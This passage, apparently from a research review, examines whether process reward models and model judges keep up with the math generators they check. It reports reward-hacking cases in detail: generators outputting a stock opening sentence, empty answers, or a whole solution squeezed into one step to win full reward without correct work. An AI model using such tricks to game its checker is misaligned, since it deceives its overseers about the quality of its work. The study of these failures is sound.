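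These results show that a strong general model can do useful checking on hard questions without special training. They don't show that checkers are keeping up with frontier generators, because GPT-6 Astra was checking smaller models.

### Does a higher score make a checker more useful?

The claim that localization scores predict usefulness has mixed support. Song and colleagues tested whether PRMs with high scores on PRMBench were also better at choosing solutions. They drew eight solutions to each problem from QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, and had seven PRMs of similar size pick one by multiplying the step scores:

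| PRM | PRMScore | Right answers, Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |

The last column averages the results on MATH and OlympiadBench. Math-Shepherd-7B did worse than guessing on PRMBench but second best at picking solutions.

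Song and colleagues measured the link with Somers' D, which is the share of PRM pairs that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It runs from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement), and 0 means no association. The average was −0.05. Seven PRMs form 21 pairs, so this is about what 10 pairs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders would give.

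Seven PRMs are too few to rule out a real association. For seven unrelated items, Somers' D is typically about 0.3 away from zero by chance. The Somers' D here also depends on the threshold used for PRMBench (Best-of-8 doesn't need one). It would have been −0.52 with the lower of Skywork-PRM-7B's two PRMScores, 36.2, because that PRM was the best at picking solutions and would have come last on PRMBench.

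By contrast, scores on PRMBench-V, a benchmark with a similar name, have a correlation of 0.86 with downstream gains. The difference may be partly due to the range of checker quality in each comparison. The seven PRMs in the table differ by only 2.4 points at Best-of-8, so small chance differences can change their order. The correlation is usually much higher when a comparison includes both poor and excellent checkers.

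Zhang and colleagues tested eleven PRMs on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.84. It falls to about 0.33 without Qwen's two released PRMs, which lead on both tests. The same data could therefore support either view, depending on which checkers someone includes.

Best-of-8 also rewards skills other than locating errors, since a model can apparently pick out promising answers without being able to find where bad ones go wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench by giving it progressively longer portions of each solution. It scored 38.9, while Qwen's PRM of the same size scored 78.3. At Best-of-8, the two models were almost level, at 68.9% and 69.3%.

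The method of combining step scores also affects how well a PRM performs. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels choose better solutions when only the last step's score counts. For PRMs trained on human labels, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better. Song and colleagues multiplied the scores for every PRM, which may have disadvantaged some of them.

A localization score can distinguish a poor checker from an excellent one, but it can't rank similar checkers by how well they choose solutions. It is more directly relevant to someone who wants to know where to look in a long proof, a use that Best-of-8 does not test.

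### Generators trained against their checkers

The errors in these benchmarks come from models that were trying to solve a problem or from a model that was told to insert errors. None of these models had learned to get past the checker being tested. When a checker supplies the reward in training, a model loses reward for the errors that the checker catches but not for those it misses, so it can learn to get past the checker.

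This selection can make errors harder to catch even if the generator has no intention to deceive. Suppose a generator makes 80 plain errors, of which the checker catches 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which it catches 20%, for a total of 76 caught. If training removes exactly those 76, 8 plain and 16 subtle errors are left. The checker would catch only 43% of these, although the number it misses would fall from 24 to about 14. The outcome is worse if the generator also starts to make subtle errors more often because they earn reward.

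Experiments on training against a checker mostly measure reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching improvement in the work. In one of these, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems, with a PRM's scores as the only reward:

- With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The generator learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.
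- With Qwen's 7B PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and nothing else.

The sentence in the second case contains no mathematical claim, so the PRM had no error to flag. When Qwen released this PRM, it had the best ProcessBench score of any open PRM of its size, but it still failed to detect a trick that a person would have caught immediately.

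Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain in reward from the Skywork PRM came from style. They rephrased the trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained generator had scored 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, even though almost none of the answers were right. The generator was too weak to solve many of these problems before training, so the PRM had few correct solutions to reward. The study doesn't show whether a different checker would have had more trouble locating the flaws in the elaborate solutions.

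Gadetsky and colleagues saw something similar with a 7B generator. Their PRM trained on human labels failed as a reward because the generator learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. When they trained another PRM the same way on labels from their unsupervised PRM, the empty responses disappeared, but the generator began to put its whole solution into one long step. That trick works against any PRM whose step scores are multiplied together. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60, while a single step with that score gives 0.95. It also leaves nothing to locate when looking for the first faulty step, because that step is the entire solution.

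Critics and other model judges can fail just as badly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty verifiers, covers many cases, most of which involve judging final answers. In one set of experiments, the judge gave only a yes or no, and 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Another judge accepted a stock phrase whatever the question, and 94% of the generator's outputs became "Thought Process:". Training worked better with judges that made fewer mistakes. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4B judge and 0.871 with a 30B judge.

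The best evidence on whether errors become harder to catch comes from outside mathematics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on medical and science questions, with a model judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges reviewed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of these criteria in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. The share did not rise during training, as it should have if the generator had been learning to fool its judge in ways the panel could detect.

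That result is reassuring but limited. A panel of models can't count errors that it also misses, and checking a response against a list is different from following a proof. The training judge was also already accurate. Before training, it agreed with the panel on 92% of its verdicts, compared with 76% to 82% for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge in the study.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why a developer can't tell from training logs whether checkers are falling behind. If a judge accepts two different answers to a problem, the logs look identical whether both answers are right or one is wrong, because the judge's verdict is the only information about correctness in the logs. Rising rewards can therefore hide a growing share of wrong answers, and finding those answers requires some source of truth other than the judge.

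*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program supplies the correct verdict on every step. The researchers weaken the checker in a specific way before training against it, so that they can trace any damage to that weakness. The paper also cites an earlier arithmetic study by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic errors in the checker led to anything from slower learning to complete collapse. The checker's overall error rate did not predict which of these outcomes occurred, which is another reason to doubt that a single benchmark score can predict what happens in training.

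Tests without any training point to the same weakness. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 solutions without changing their correctness and scored them with five PRMs. Math-Shepherd and Skywork's PRM were most sensitive to changes of position, while Qwen's and DeepSeek's were most sensitive to extra steps. The PRM that was most accurate on ordinary solutions could do worse than others on the altered ones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the usual evaluations never test a PRM on solutions optimized against its own scores. Some work it cites trains the generator and the PRM together, so that the PRM keeps training on harder flawed solutions.

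Generators in these experiments found simple tricks when their checkers had obvious weaknesses. The experiments with PRMs used generators of at most 7 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether a much stronger generator would make subtle errors that no available checker can locate.

### The case for each side

The best case that checkers are falling behind starts with what the best critics miss on difficult work today, and it does not need the comparison between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. GPT-5 failed to name the right step in 37% of the flawed olympiad proofs. Even with proofs split into modules, GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the errors that mathematicians had found in AI-written research proofs. Such proofs have no answer key, few people can referee them, and formalizing them all would be expensive. If developers train generators against these critics, the remaining errors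 will tend to be ones the critics miss, and they will not appear in the training logs.

The best counterargument is that better generators make a checker's approval more reliable, even if the checker stays the same. When GPT-5 judged every step in Hard2Verify, it accepted 36 of the 42 flawless proofs and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so 78% of the proofs it accepted were flawless. If a later generator wrote flawless proofs 80% of the time and GPT-5 checked them equally well, about 98% of the accepted proofs would be flawless. That share would fall back to its 2025 level of 78% only if errors became so subtle that GPT-5 accepted 95% of the flawed proofs. At that point, however, the checker would add almost nothing, because 80% of the proofs would be flawless before any checking.

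The claim that checkers improve more slowly than generators is the most doubtful. The benchmarks test new checkers on the same solutions, so they can't compare the two rates of improvement. Critics' scores in 2025 suggest rapid progress, and the flat scores since then may reflect the limits of the labels. The claim that benchmark errors resemble the ones that matter is also poorly tested, but if it is false, checkers are doing worse than their scores suggest.
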